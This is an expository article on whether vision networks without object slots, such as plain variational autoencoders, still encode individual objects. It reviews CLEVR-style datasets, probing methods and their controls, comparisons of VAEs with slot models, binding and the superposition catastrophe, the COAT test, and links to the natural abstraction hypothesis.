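# Object information in neural networks that have no built-in object representation

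## What it means for a network without slots to represent objects

A neural network that processes images turns each image into numbers, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. Researchers call the numbers at a given layer a representation. Some vision models divide the representation into slots, a fixed set of vectors each meant to hold one object. Most vision models, including plain autoencoders (which compress an image and rebuild it), vision transformers, video predictors and image generators, have no such division. Researchers have not settled whether these models nevertheless encode individual objects with the right attributes attached to each. The answer bears on the wider hypothesis that very different learners arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured.

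### Scenes with a known list of objects

Most experiments on this question use images or videos rendered by a graphics program. The program draws each scene from a list of objects, so researchers can check a model against that list. With a photograph, somebody has to decide by hand what the objects are and where each one ends.

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known set of this kind, 100,000 images for testing how well AI systems answer questions about pictures. Each scene contains three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, and in one of eight colours. A program randomly picks the number of objects, their properties and their positions.

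One scene in the Hugging Face copy of the CLEVR dataset has five objects. Their centres are at pixels (342, 162), (285, 163), (121, 142), (224, 117) and (196, 84), counting across and then down. The second and fifth objects are large and the other three are small. The format also has fields for each object's rotation, colour, material, shape and position in three dimensions. The thesis *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives a full description of an example object, a small cyan metal cube at position (0.95, −2.83, 0.35), where the last number is the height.

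A list of each object's attributes records which attributes go together, and that matters as much as the attributes themselves. One question about the sample image in the CLEVR paper is whether a sphere the same size as the metal cube is made of the same material as the small red sphere. A system with only a tally of the colours, shapes and materials in the picture could not answer it. The system would also need binding, an encoding of which features or image regions belong to the same object.

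Four other sets of rendered scenes recur in this research:

- Multi-dSprites consists of flat coloured shapes that can overlap, up to five in an image.
- CLEVRTex keeps the CLEVR type of arrangement but covers objects and background with varied textures, so that a patch of uniform colour no longer marks out an object.
- Super-CLEVR replaces the blocks with vehicles, such as cars and aeroplanes, that have parts of their own.
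- MOVi-C contains short videos of scanned everyday objects that fall and collide in front of photographic backgrounds.

Rendered scenes are easier than photographs in some ways. CLEVR's program never lets two objects intersect, keeps every object at least partly visible and leaves a margin between object centres. In *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022) note another limitation of their five synthetic datasets, which include CLEVR and Multi-dSprites. An object's properties are independent of each other and of its neighbours' properties, whereas in photographs bananas are mostly yellow and plates tend to lie on tables. A rendered scene's list of objects also contains only what the designers chose to count as an object. Dittadi and colleagues point out that one could equally treat faces and edges as the objects and work out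 the shapes from those.

### Slots and distributed representations

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) lists the three properties usually expected of an object representation: separation, common format and disentanglement. Separation means that information about one object does not interfere with information about another, and that the features of an object act as a unit. Common format means that every object is described in the same way, so a network can compare any two of them. Disentanglement means that attributes such as colour and shape occupy different parts of the description and can vary independently.

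A slot model, such as Slot Attention or MONet, turns an image into a set of vectors z₁, …, z_K and processes each with the same weights, so the slots share a common format by design. The design also provides separate slots for separate objects, but the model still has to learn to put one object in each, and a slot can end up with two objects or half of one. The design does not ensure disentanglement within a slot.

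A distributed representation has no part set aside for any one object. In the simplest case, it is a single vector for the whole picture. Greff and colleagues argue that an ordinary fully connected network then faces a dilemma. If it shares features such as "red" and "cube" between objects, it may not preserve which feature belongs to which object. If it learns separate features for each object, the objects' representations lack a common format and are hard to compare.

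There are ways out of the dilemma on paper. One that Greff and colleagues describe is the tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1990. Each object has an attribute vector f and a role vector r, which works as a tag. For two objects the representation is the matrix

T = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ

Suppose the roles are r₁ = (1, 1) and r₂ = (1, −1). The first column of T is then f₁ + f₂ and the second is f₁ − f₂. Both objects contribute to every entry, but half the sum of the columns is exactly f₁, and half their difference is f₂. The objects can be recovered this way, as linear combinations of the columns, whenever the role vectors are linearly independent. If each role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the columns of T are slots. A network could therefore keep objects separate without a visible division into slots, and its architecture alone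 doesn't show whether it does.

The distinction between slot models and other networks is also not sharp. Convolutional networks, the standard image networks of the 2010s, use shared weights to produce a grid of vectors, one for each location. Greff and colleagues call these "spatial slots". They also list self-attention models, the family that includes transformers, among the architectures with slots in the most general sense. A vision transformer divides an image into small squares called patches and gives each patch its own vector, so the vectors share a common format from the start. But a large cube covers many patches, and nothing in the design marks those patches as parts of one object.

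Writing in 2020, Greff and colleagues did not expect networks to learn to represent objects unaided. They took networks' persistent failure to generalise systematically as evidence that symbol-like processing does not arise as a by-product of learning. When image classifiers seemed to have learned objects, Greff and colleagues thought the features were best understood as "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". Their view rests largely on classifiers trained on photographs, and later experiments can test whether it holds for other kinds of model.

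### Four grades of evidence

"The network represents the red cube" can mean several things, and different experiments establish different ones. Most cases fall into four grades.

| Object information is… | What an experiment has to show | What that would look like in a CLEVR scene |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Some trained predictor, however large, recovers a property from the representation of new images | A deep network, given the representation, names the colour of each object |
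| Easily decodable | A small predictor recovers the property, preferably from few examples | A weighted sum of the numbers is enough to give the cube's colour |
| Kept separate for each object | Attributes stay attached to the right object, and a change to one object leaves the encoding of the others alone | Repainting the cube does not disturb the numbers that encode the sphere |
| Used by the model | A change to the encoded property changes the model's output to match | After an edit to the encoded colour, the model draws a blue cube where it would have drawn a red one |

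A claim in a later row does not always imply the earlier ones. A model can use object information in a form too tangled for any small predictor to extract. It can also represent objects separately at a layer whose contents have no effect on its output.

### Why decodability alone is weak

Researchers test for the first two grades with a probe, a small model trained to predict a known property from a network's representation while the network's weights stay fixed. They run a few thousand images through the network and store the representation of each. The scene lists supply the correct answers. The researchers then train the probe on some of the images and measure its accuracy on the rest.

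The simplest probe is linear. It computes softmax(Ah + b) from a representation h, where training sets the matrix A and the vector b, and softmax turns the result into probabilities for the possible answers. A larger probe has hidden layers, as in softmax(W₂g(W₁h)), where g replaces negative numbers with zero. When a scene contains several objects, the researcher must also match each prediction to an object, which is awkward when the representation does not list the objects.

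High accuracy can mean very little, because the pixels already contain every visible property. Write X for the image, Y for a property such as the cube's colour, and h(X) for the representation. Information theory then guarantees that

I(Y; h(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is the information that one quantity carries about another. Processing can lose information about the scene and cannot add any. If the network has lost nothing, a strong enough probe can do all the work of vision by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, put this in general terms: on top of a lossless encoding, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task.

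At the first grade, a probe's failure is more informative than its success. If a strong probe trained on plenty of data cannot recover the colour of the cube, the network has probably discarded it. Success shows only that the network has kept the colour, which is true of any autoencoder that reconstructs its input well.

### Controls that give a probe its meaning

Researchers therefore compare a probe's score with baselines. The lowest baseline is a constant guess that ignores the image. In CLEVR, this is right about 12.5% of the time for colour, 33.3% for shape and 50% for size or material. Johnson and colleagues confirmed these levels with two systems that answered questions without seeing the image. Dittadi and colleagues likewise compared every probe with the best constant guess.

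Two further comparisons apply the same probe to different inputs. If the probe does as well on raw pixels, the network's processing has not made the property easier to find. If it does as well on a network of the same design with random weights, the result is due to the architecture rather than training. For example, a convolutional network with random weights still preserves roughly where things are in the image, so a high score for position may not be due to training.

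Scrambled labels test how well a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang developed this control for language, using ELMo, a 2018 language model. The real task was to label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its category. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one.

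A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one was flexible enough to learn the random task almost as well.

CLEVR would allow a similar control, in which a researcher gives each of the 96 combinations of shape, size, material and colour an arbitrary label. If a probe learned those labels as readily as the real colours, its accuracy would reflect its own capacity to memorise.

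Probe size matters for the same reason. When Hewitt and Liang cut the probe's hidden layer to 10 units, accuracy on the real task fell from 97.3% to 97.2%, while selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably increase selectivity. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy may be higher just because the word is easier to identify from that layer.

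*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but objects to the random task used in this control. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same label, so the best possible model for the task only memorises. The control therefore measures the ability to memorise, which may not be what inflated the real score. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels using the representation. A property that takes a large probe or many examples to extract requires more bits, so the measure is close to what "easily decodable" is meant to capture. The paper also reports that the measure does not need the careful tuning of probe size that selectivity does.

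Scrambling labels works best when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will help it recover an answer. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control removes that advantage by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes still outperform it. Location in an image is a similar shortcut when some colours or shapes appear more often in one part of the frame.

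Even a well-controlled probe cannot establish that a model uses the information the probe found. Testing this requires changing the representation and observing how the model's output changes. If a probe has identified a direction that tracks the cube's colour, a researcher can shift the representation along that direction and run the rest of the network. A matching change in the cube's colour in the output is evidence that the model uses that information. If the sphere beside the cube also stays the same, that is evidence that the model represents the two objects separately.

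Interventions need their own controls. Changing the activations by the same amount in a random direction should not have the same effect. A large change can also produce activations that no real image would, and the output may then change because the network has stopped working normally.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Much of the wider interest in these experiments comes from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, observes that only a little of the information in one part of the world matters far away from it. For example, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation, because noise in between hides the other details. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that most human concepts are low-dimensional summaries like this,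 and that a wide range of learners converge on approximately the same ones.

The hypothesis combines three claims: the world permits such summaries, people think in terms of them, and other learners find them too. Experiments on slot-free networks mainly test the third. The natural test is to train a learner on a simulated world whose abstractions are already known, then look for them inside the learner. A rendered scene with a list of its objects comes close to such a world. If many different learners should find any concept, "solid object" is a good candidate. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, argues for this on the basis of compression. An atom-by-atom description of an apple has around 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but a handful of variables such as position and momentum are often enough. The post predicts that brains, video codecs and visual machine learning models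 will all represent bodies in space.

If a network without slots encodes objects, how much this supports the hypothesis depends on the grade. Decodability provides hardly any support, since objects could also be decoded from the pixels. Separation and use provide much more, because the network could have organised the same information in other ways. Finding objects in a slot model provides little support, as its designers built in slots to hold them.

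A negative result is harder to interpret. In a reply under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the post that introduced his project, Wentworth allows that not every mind uses every natural abstraction. People on an island near the equator may never need the concept of snow. Similarly, a network trained on a task for which objects are useless could do without them, and this wouldn't refute the hypothesis. This allowance protects the hypothesis from unfair tests, but it also makes any failure easy to explain away. A negative result would count against the hypothesis if a capable network, trained on a task that objects clearly make easier, did well but still showed no trace of them under careful probing and intervention.

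Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two learners that make the same predictions about an environment but may use different internal variables. They prove that, under certain conditions, one learner's variables must be a function of the other's. In terms of the four grades, this guarantees decodability, but only for learners whose predictions already agree at least approximately. The function may not be simple, and neither learner is guaranteed to keep its objects separate.

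Other commenters doubt the strong form of the hypothesis. One reader of Wentworth's post notes that cultures and academic fields produce different abstractions even though human brains are much alike, and separates the claim that useful abstractions exist from the claim that there is a unique set of them. Block worlds are an easy test of the second claim because nearly everyone would divide a CLEVR scene into the same objects, whereas people do disagree about whether a handle is part of a cup.

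### Three sources of built-in structure

The designers of a network without slots still influence whether it represents objects, because its architecture, training objective (the quantity that training optimises) and training data can each make this more or less likely.

A network's architecture determines which computations are easy for it. Convolution treats every location alike, so it favours features that can appear anywhere, while a narrow bottleneck forces some kind of compression. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes how an image change that people barely notice can make an ordinary classifier label a picture of an apple as a toaster. The training images alone were not enough to produce a human-like concept. When researchers trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, the changes needed to fool them became ones that people recognise, such as adding spikes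 and green colour to turn an elephant into a dinosaur.

The training objective determines how much each error adds to the loss. Pixel reconstruction measures error at every pixel, so a large background can add more to the loss than a small object. Training a network to produce similar outputs for two crops of the same photograph encourages it to represent whatever the crops have in common, which in many photographs is the main object.

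The data also reflect human choices. Photographers aim at objects and tend to centre them. The program that generates CLEVR images spaces the objects out and gives each a single colour. A commenter under Wentworth's post points out that training on captioned images directly rewards a model for learning the categories of the English language.

Not all of these influences count against convergence. Another commenter, replying to *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, argues that the pressures to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently are close to universal. The hypothesis gains support if object representations appear because of those pressures, but it loses much of its interest if they appear only with one kind of attention layer or only in centred photographs.

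Dittadi (2022) writes in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* that our understanding of which built-in assumptions lead to good object representations is still limited. An experiment that tests this has to vary the architecture, the training data or the training objective while holding the other two as steady as possible. Training autoencoders with and without slots on the same rendered images isolates the effect of architecture reasonably well, since the data are identical and both kinds of model learn by reconstructing their input.

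## Plain variational autoencoders compared with slot models

Dittadi and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on five sets of rendered scenes. They trained four slot models (MONet, GENESIS, Slot Attention and SPACE) and two variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress the whole image into a single vector. They then froze each model and trained probes to predict every object's properties from the model's representation.

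The five datasets include Multi-dSprites and CLEVR, limited to scenes of three to six objects. Tetrominoes shows three Tetris pieces on a black background, Shapestacks shows towers of two to six blocks, and Objects Room shows one to three objects in a room. Objects Room has no labels for object properties, so the probes cover only the other four.

Training the same network from different random starting weights can give different results, so Dittadi and colleagues trained each slot model ten times on each dataset and each VAE five times, for a total of 200 slot models and 50 VAEs.

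The VAEs had plenty of room to store a scene, because their vector had 64 numbers for every slot that a slot model would normally use on the same dataset. On CLEVR, where slot models normally use seven slots, the vector had 448 numbers, compared with 112 for MONet, whose slots held 16 each.

### How a VAE is trained

A VAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an image x, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the vector. Training then draws random noise ε from a standard normal distribution and computes z = μ + σε, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from z. Both networks adjust their weights to increase

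L(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is higher when the reconstruction is more accurate. The second penalizes the distance between the encoder's distribution, q(z | x), and a standard normal distribution, p(z). For each number in the vector, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is zero for every image when μ is always 0 and σ is always 1, in which case the number is noise and carries no information about the scene. To store a fact about the scene, the encoder has to move μ away from zero or make σ smaller, and either change increases the penalty.

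A VAE therefore tends to drop details that would increase the penalty more than they would reduce the reconstruction error. Dittadi saw this in early experiments on rendered images of a robot finger and a cube, with the penalty multiplied by four. Some VAEs left out the cube's rotation and reconstructed the cube as a cylinder of the right colour in the right place, which is roughly what a cube looks like when averaged over all its rotations.

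Neither term of L mentions objects, and many different encodings allow the same reconstruction.

The two VAEs differ in their decoders. One expands the vector into a small grid with fully connected layers, then enlarges the grid with convolutions. The other is a broadcast decoder, which copies the whole vector to every cell of a grid and adds the cell's coordinates before the convolutions.

### Turning one vector into a list of objects

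The probe for a slot model takes one slot as input and outputs one object's properties, using the same weights for every slot. A VAE has no slots, so its probe takes the whole latent vector and outputs K sets of properties at once, where K is the number of slots a slot model would have.

If a scene contains a red cube and a blue sphere, a probe can correctly describe them in either order, but training has to compare each description with one particular object. If the correct answers came in random order, a right answer would count as wrong half the time, and the probe would do best by describing an average of the two objects twice.

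One solution, loss matching, is to choose the order after the probe has answered. The researcher computes the prediction loss for every pair of object and description. In this scene the losses might be:

| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Blue sphere | 0.2 | 3.1 |

If the first description is paired with the cube and the second with the sphere, the total is 2.9 + 3.1 = 6.0. For the other pairing, the total is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so training uses that one. With six objects and seven descriptions, there are 5,040 possible pairings. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the pairing with the lowest total without trying them all. The leftover description does not count towards the loss.

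The other solution is a fixed sort order, which Dittadi and colleagues took from *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference* (2019). The researcher sorts the objects by one property, breaks ties with a second property, and so on. Each description must then match the object at the same position in the sorted list.

Sorting requires the probe to compute the objects' order as well as read out their properties. If an ideal vector contains the horizontal positions of two objects, x₁ and x₂, the position of the leftmost object is min(x₁, x₂). This is not a linear function, so a linear probe would make errors even with this ideal vector. With loss matching, the same probe could output x₁ and x₂ in either order and get a perfect score. Dittadi and colleagues base their main results on loss matching.

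Loss matching does not fully remove the difficulty. If two identical spheres circle each other until they have swapped places, the final image is the same as the first, so the probe must output the same list. But if the first description in the list had tracked one sphere continuously, it would now give the other sphere's starting position. The list therefore has to jump at some point during the swap. The encoder and the probe are both continuous functions, so they can only approximate the jump, and they make errors near it. A slot model has the same problem when it assigns objects to slots, before the probe is applied.

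### What a constant guess can score

Both solutions let a probe score well without any information from the image. For example, if two objects have independent x positions, uniform between 0 and 1, and are sorted by x, a probe can do this by always predicting 1/3 for the left object and 2/3 for the right one.

The usual score for a numerical property is R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true values. A uniform position has a variance of 1/12. The left object's position has a variance of only 1/18 around its mean of 1/3, and the right object's position has the same variance around 2/3. The constant guess therefore scores

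R² = 1 − (1/18)/(1/12) = 1/3

A slot probe that ignores its input gives the same answer for every slot. The best such answer is 1/2, which scores an R² of 0, so an R² of 1/3 would show that a slot contains some information about position. The same score would show nothing about a VAE's vector, because a probe on that vector can reach 1/3 while ignoring its input.

The effect grows with the number of objects. For n objects in sorted order, the constant guess scores (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for three objects and about 0.71 for six.

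Loss matching also inflates the baseline. If x is the only property, the lowest-loss pairing always matches the lower guess to the left object, so the constant guess scores 1/3 again. The baseline is inflated for categories too. If each of two objects is small or large with equal probability, a probe that always predicts "one small, one large" gets both right when the sizes differ and one right when they are the same, so its accuracy is 75%. A slot probe that does not use its input gets 50%.

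The real probes predict several properties at once, and the pairing depends on all of them, so the baseline can't be calculated with a simple formula. Dittadi and colleagues instead found it by using gradient descent to adjust a random list of object properties, without any input from the image. They repeated this with ten random starts.

### Results by property

Dittadi and colleagues trained each probe on the representations of 10,000 images and tested it on 2,000 others. The probes ranged from a linear model to a network with three hidden layers of 256 units. The VAEs generally scored lower than the slot models, though not always by much. How to interpret the VAE scores depends heavily on the baseline they are compared with.

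| Dataset | Property | Result for the VAEs |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | Colour and size | Well above the baseline; a linear probe is enough, and larger ones add little |
| CLEVR | x and y position | Good scores, but with a high baseline |
| Multi-dSprites | Scale, x and y position | Good scores, but with a high baseline |
| Tetrominoes | Colour | Well above the baseline |
| Tetrominoes | x and y position | Good scores, but with a high baseline |
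| Tetrominoes | Shape (19 kinds) | No better than the baseline with a linear probe; fairly accurate with one or two hidden layers |
| Shapestacks | Colour | No better than the baseline with a linear probe; fairly accurate with one or two hidden layers, though the baseline is high |

A linear probe can recover colour and size in CLEVR from the VAEs' representations, though significantly less well than from slots, so these properties reach the second grade of evidence. Recovering shape in Tetrominoes takes a nonlinear probe. In many other cases, larger probes did not improve recovery from the VAEs much.

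Slot models sometimes needed larger probes too. In CLEVR, a probe with a hidden layer predicted colour from Slot Attention, and shape from both MONet and Slot Attention, noticeably better than a linear probe did. On Tetrominoes, a linear probe predicted shape perfectly from Slot Attention, but the other three slot models needed larger probes.

A high score for a single property does not show binding. Suppose a VAE's vector contained only a tally of the colours in the scene, such as one red and one blue. The probe could output one red object and one blue object and guess their shapes and positions. Loss matching would then pair the red description with the red object and the blue description with the blue object, and the colour score would be perfect.

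Scoring two properties together could provide better evidence of whether the representation records which properties belong to the same object. If a scene contains a large red object and a small blue one, and the probe answers "small red, large blue", neither description matches an object in both colour and size. A researcher could count how often a description gets every attribute of its object right, and compare this with the score achievable from knowing only how many objects have each colour and how many have each size. Dittadi and colleagues score each property separately, so their results do not settle the question.

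One experiment by Dittadi and colleagues comes closer to testing the third grade, separation. They changed one object in each test image and checked whether the probes could still describe the other objects. Depending on the dataset, they gave the object a new colour, repainted it in the style of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, or added a triangle, a shape that never occurs in Multi-dSprites. For the slot models, predictions about the altered object often became much worse, while those about the other objects hardly changed. The VAEs showed a similar pattern, but their scores were often so close to the baseline that Dittadi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion.

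### Scenes with more objects than in training

Dittadi and colleagues trained all the CLEVR models on scenes with at most six objects, then tested them on scenes with more. Reconstruction error rose more for the VAEs than for the slot models. Surprisingly, the VAEs' reconstructions still seemed to contain the right number of objects, though some objects had the wrong size, colour or shape.

Nothing in a VAE's design makes it likely to draw a seventh object, and a VAE that had only learned to store and blend familiar scenes would have no obvious way to do so. Success suggests that the encoder and decoder had learned something reusable about individual objects, or at least about patches of colour at particular locations. The second possibility is hard to rule out on CLEVR, because each object has a single colour and stands a little apart from its neighbours.

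The evidence is also mostly visual. Dittadi shows reconstructions of four randomly chosen scenes by all ten VAEs trained on CLEVR, without counting errors object by object. If an object has the wrong colour, the VAE may have given it a neighbour's colour, which would be a binding error, or stored its colour imprecisely. Random sampling of z accounts for some of the differences between reconstructions, but Dittadi does not think it explains the wrong attributes.

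Slots did not guarantee success on this test either. SPACE handled additional objects very well, but Slot Attention did not always do so, even with more slots.

Probes are less suitable for this test. A slot model can add slots, and the same small probe processes each one. A VAE probe with outputs for seven objects can describe at most seven, and it never used all seven outputs in training. A low score could mean that the VAE's vector lacks the information or that the probe does not extrapolate.

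### How fair the comparison is

Dittadi and colleagues conclude that in the VAEs "the information is present but less easily accessible". The claim that the information is present is well supported for the properties that probes recovered well above the baseline. For the other properties, reconstructions are better evidence than probes. The decoder receives only the vector, so if it consistently draws an object in the right place, the vector must contain that object's position in some form.

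The second half is harder to judge because the VAE probes had a more difficult task. Dittadi gives several reasons for this and calls the comparison "arguably still not entirely fair".

The first reason is that the VAE needs a much larger probe. In CLEVR, a full description of an object takes 17 numbers: eight for colour, three for shape, two each for size and material, and one each for x and y. A linear probe on a 64-number slot therefore has 64 × 17 = 1,088 weights, not counting biases. The VAE probe maps 448 numbers to seven such descriptions, or 7 × 17 = 119 numbers, so it has 448 × 119 = 53,312 weights, 49 times as many.

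The slot probe also trains on more examples. It uses the same weights for every object, so 10,000 images with three to six objects each provide 30,000 to 60,000 examples. The VAE probe has separate weights for each place in its list, so training on red objects listed first doesn't help it recognise red objects listed second.

This disadvantage is probably small for the linear probe, because each of its outputs has only 448 weights, and 10,000 images are a reasonable number for fitting them. The probes with hidden layers have a different problem. They had 256 units per layer for both kinds of model, so a VAE probe had to describe the whole scene with the same number of units that a slot probe had for one object. Adding more layers often didn't help the VAEs, but this doesn't show that wider layers would have failed too. Training also stopped after at most 6,000 steps, or earlier if the validation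 loss had barely improved over 750 steps, and a probe learning a harder task may need longer.

Other features of the study favoured the VAEs. Their baselines were often higher, so the same score required less information from the image. The VAEs were also fairly large, and only the largest slot models had a comparable number of parameters. Their size is partly justified because a VAE's decoder has to draw the whole image at once, while most slot models can use a simpler decoder that draws one object at a time.

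Predicting a list of objects is easier for slot models because they already output a list of vectors. To help separate the effect of the task from that of the representation, a researcher could concatenate the slots of a trained slot model and give the resulting vector to the same kind of probe that the VAEs had. A drop to the VAEs' level would show that the whole-scene probe explains their lower scores, whereas a score that stayed high would show that the VAE's encoding is harder to use. The study does not include this control, or probes on raw pixels or untrained encoders.

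The matching problem does not arise when a question has a single answer. *GENESIS* (2019), the paper that introduced the slot model of that name, tested classifiers on whole-scene properties of rendered block towers from Shapestacks, including tower height.

| Model | Accuracy on tower height |
|---|---|
| MONet | 88.4% |
| GENESIS-S, a variant of GENESIS | 80.8% |
| GENESIS | 80.3% |
| VAE with a broadcast decoder | 78.6% |
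| VAE with a deconvolutional decoder | 67.5% |
| Random guess | 22.8% |

The better VAE came within 1.7 points of GENESIS, although MONet was well ahead of both. The two VAEs differed by 11.1 points, so on this task the choice of decoder mattered more than the difference between the better VAE and GENESIS. Predicting height is a fairly easy test because the model does not have to connect any block with its colour or shape. A second task, predicting whether the tower would stay up, depends on how individual blocks sit on each other. Both versions of GENESIS did better on it than MONet and both VAEs.

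These results make it less likely that slots' advantage comes entirely from how Dittadi and colleagues matched objects. They also suggest that the advantage can be small when the question does not require a list. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) extends this approach by comparing representations on questions about images, but it builds on pretrained vision encoders.

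Dittadi found the slot models rather sensitive to their settings and random starting weights, whereas VAEs are generally easier to train. Simpler models might be sufficient given enough data and large enough networks, but this is also an open question. The experiments with the 50 VAEs don't test this, since each VAE was trained on a single synthetic dataset of at most 90,000 images.

### Textured objects

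CLEVR and Multi-dSprites give each object one colour, so a model can separate many objects by grouping similar pixels. Papa, Winther and Dittadi (2022), in *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures*, removed this shortcut by repainting the objects in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* while leaving the backgrounds plain. They tested only MONet and Slot Attention, so the study does not measure plain VAEs directly, but it affects how to interpret comparisons between VAEs and slot models.

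MONet mostly separated the textured images by colour. Its slots contained similarly coloured fragments of several objects, and single objects were spread across several slots. Papa and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings without solving the problem. Slot Attention blurred the textures but kept whole objects together much better than MONet did. With a deeper encoder and decoder, it separated objects and reconstructed images better still.

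Papa and colleagues attribute the difference between Slot Attention and MONet to architecture. Slot Attention reconstructs an object's outline and appearance from the same slot, whereas MONet uses a separate network to determine the outlines, so its slots need to store only plain colours. Slots alone were therefore not enough to separate textured objects.

The study also shows that reconstruction quality can be a misleading guide to how well a model represents objects. Before the models were improved, MONet reconstructed the textured images considerably more accurately than Slot Attention, but probes recovered object properties less well from its slots. Across all the models, probe scores were closely related to how well a model separated the objects and only weakly related to reconstruction error. Part of the reason is that the probes predicted only properties that the new textures left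 unchanged, such as shape and position, so a model could fail to reproduce the brushstrokes and still keep the information needed to predict those properties.

Making the slots larger did not solve this. It reduced reconstruction error in both models, though only up to a point in Slot Attention, and it made MONet's separation worse. In the earlier study with plain objects, lower reconstruction error accompanied better probe scores in every dataset, so it was a useful guide when the true outlines were unavailable. A VAE has no predicted outlines to check, and Dittadi and colleagues used reconstruction error to choose which VAEs to display for each dataset. That is reasonable for CLEVR's plain objects, but on textured scenes the VAE with the lowest reconstruction error may not encode the objects best.

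## Whether a single image vector keeps objects apart

Suppose a network describes a whole scene with one vector, and every feature in the scene adds a fixed vector of its own. In the simplest case, each feature has its own number:

red = (1, 0, 0, 0), blue = (0, 1, 0, 0), cube = (0, 0, 1, 0), sphere = (0, 0, 0, 1)

A scene with a red cube and a blue sphere then has the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), and so does a scene with a blue cube and a red sphere. A probe can detect that the scene contains red, blue, a cube and a sphere, but no probe of any size can recover which colour goes with which shape, because the two scenes have identical vectors. Choosing different vectors for the features would not help, since both scenes would still be the sum of the same four vectors.

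Neural-network researchers call this the superposition catastrophe, a name that goes back to the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg's work in the 1980s. The same problem arises in a brain whose neurons each respond to one feature. When two objects are in view, the neurons for all their features are active together, and that activity doesn't show which features belong to the same object.

Binding can survive if each object instead adds a vector for its particular combination of features. Writing u for these vectors, the two scenes differ whenever

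u(red cube) + u(blue sphere) ≠ u(blue cube) + u(red sphere)

If each combination's vector is just the sum of its features' vectors, the two sides are equal again, so the vector must include something besides that sum. One option is a separate number for every combination, but CLEVR has 96 combinations of only 15 feature values, and this scheme cannot encode a combination that never occurred in training.

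Multiplication needs fewer numbers. Let red and cube each have a second vector (1, 1), and let blue and sphere each have (1, −1). Each object's vector is the entry-by-entry product of its colour and shape vectors, and the scene's vector is the sum of its objects' vectors. The red cube and blue sphere give (1, 1) + (1, 1) = (2, 2), while the blue cube and red sphere give (1, −1) + (1, −1) = (2, −2). Appending these two numbers to the original four separates the scenes, and the same rule works for any colour and shape.

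### The Compositional Object Algebra Test

Xie, Morcos and colleagues (2022), in *COAT*, introduced a test of whether objects add up in this way, which they called the Compositional Object Algebra Test. It works on any vector, with or without slots. Each test case consists of four CLEVR scenes. Scene B is scene A with one or more extra objects, such as two blue rubber cubes. Scene D is scene C with the same objects added in the same places. If every object adds its own vector, the difference between B and A is the vector for the two cubes, and adding it to C gives D:

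z_B − z_A + z_C = z_D

The four points then form a parallelogram. To score a model, Xie and colleagues measure the distance L between the two sides of this equation and compare it with the average distance when a random scene D̂ replaces D:

COAT = 1 − L(z_A, z_B, z_C, z_D) / E[L(z_A, z_B, z_C, z_D̂)]

A perfect parallelogram scores 100%, and a model that gets no closer to D than to a random scene scores 0%. A second version of the score uses the angle between z_B − z_A and z_D − z_C, so it checks only whether the two changes point in the same direction.

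Raw pixels already do well on this test. If the added cubes don't overlap anything, subtracting image A from image B and adding image C produces almost exactly image D. Pixels score 97.18% on such scenes. Xie and colleagues therefore searched 100,000 scenes for 1,600 test cases with heavy occlusion, where the pixel arithmetic produces visible errors. Pixels still score 75.47% on these cases, which is the baseline for every model.

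A model must also pass a set of checks before it gets a score. Each check replaces D with a wrong scene D′, and the model's prediction z_B − z_A + z_C should be closer to D than to D′. Some wrong scenes lack an object or have a different one, and others change the colour, material, shape or size of one object. The last wrong scene is the faulty picture that pixel arithmetic produces. The threshold is low, because with 1,600 cases and the significance level Xie and colleagues chose, a model passes if it is right slightly more than 53% of the time.

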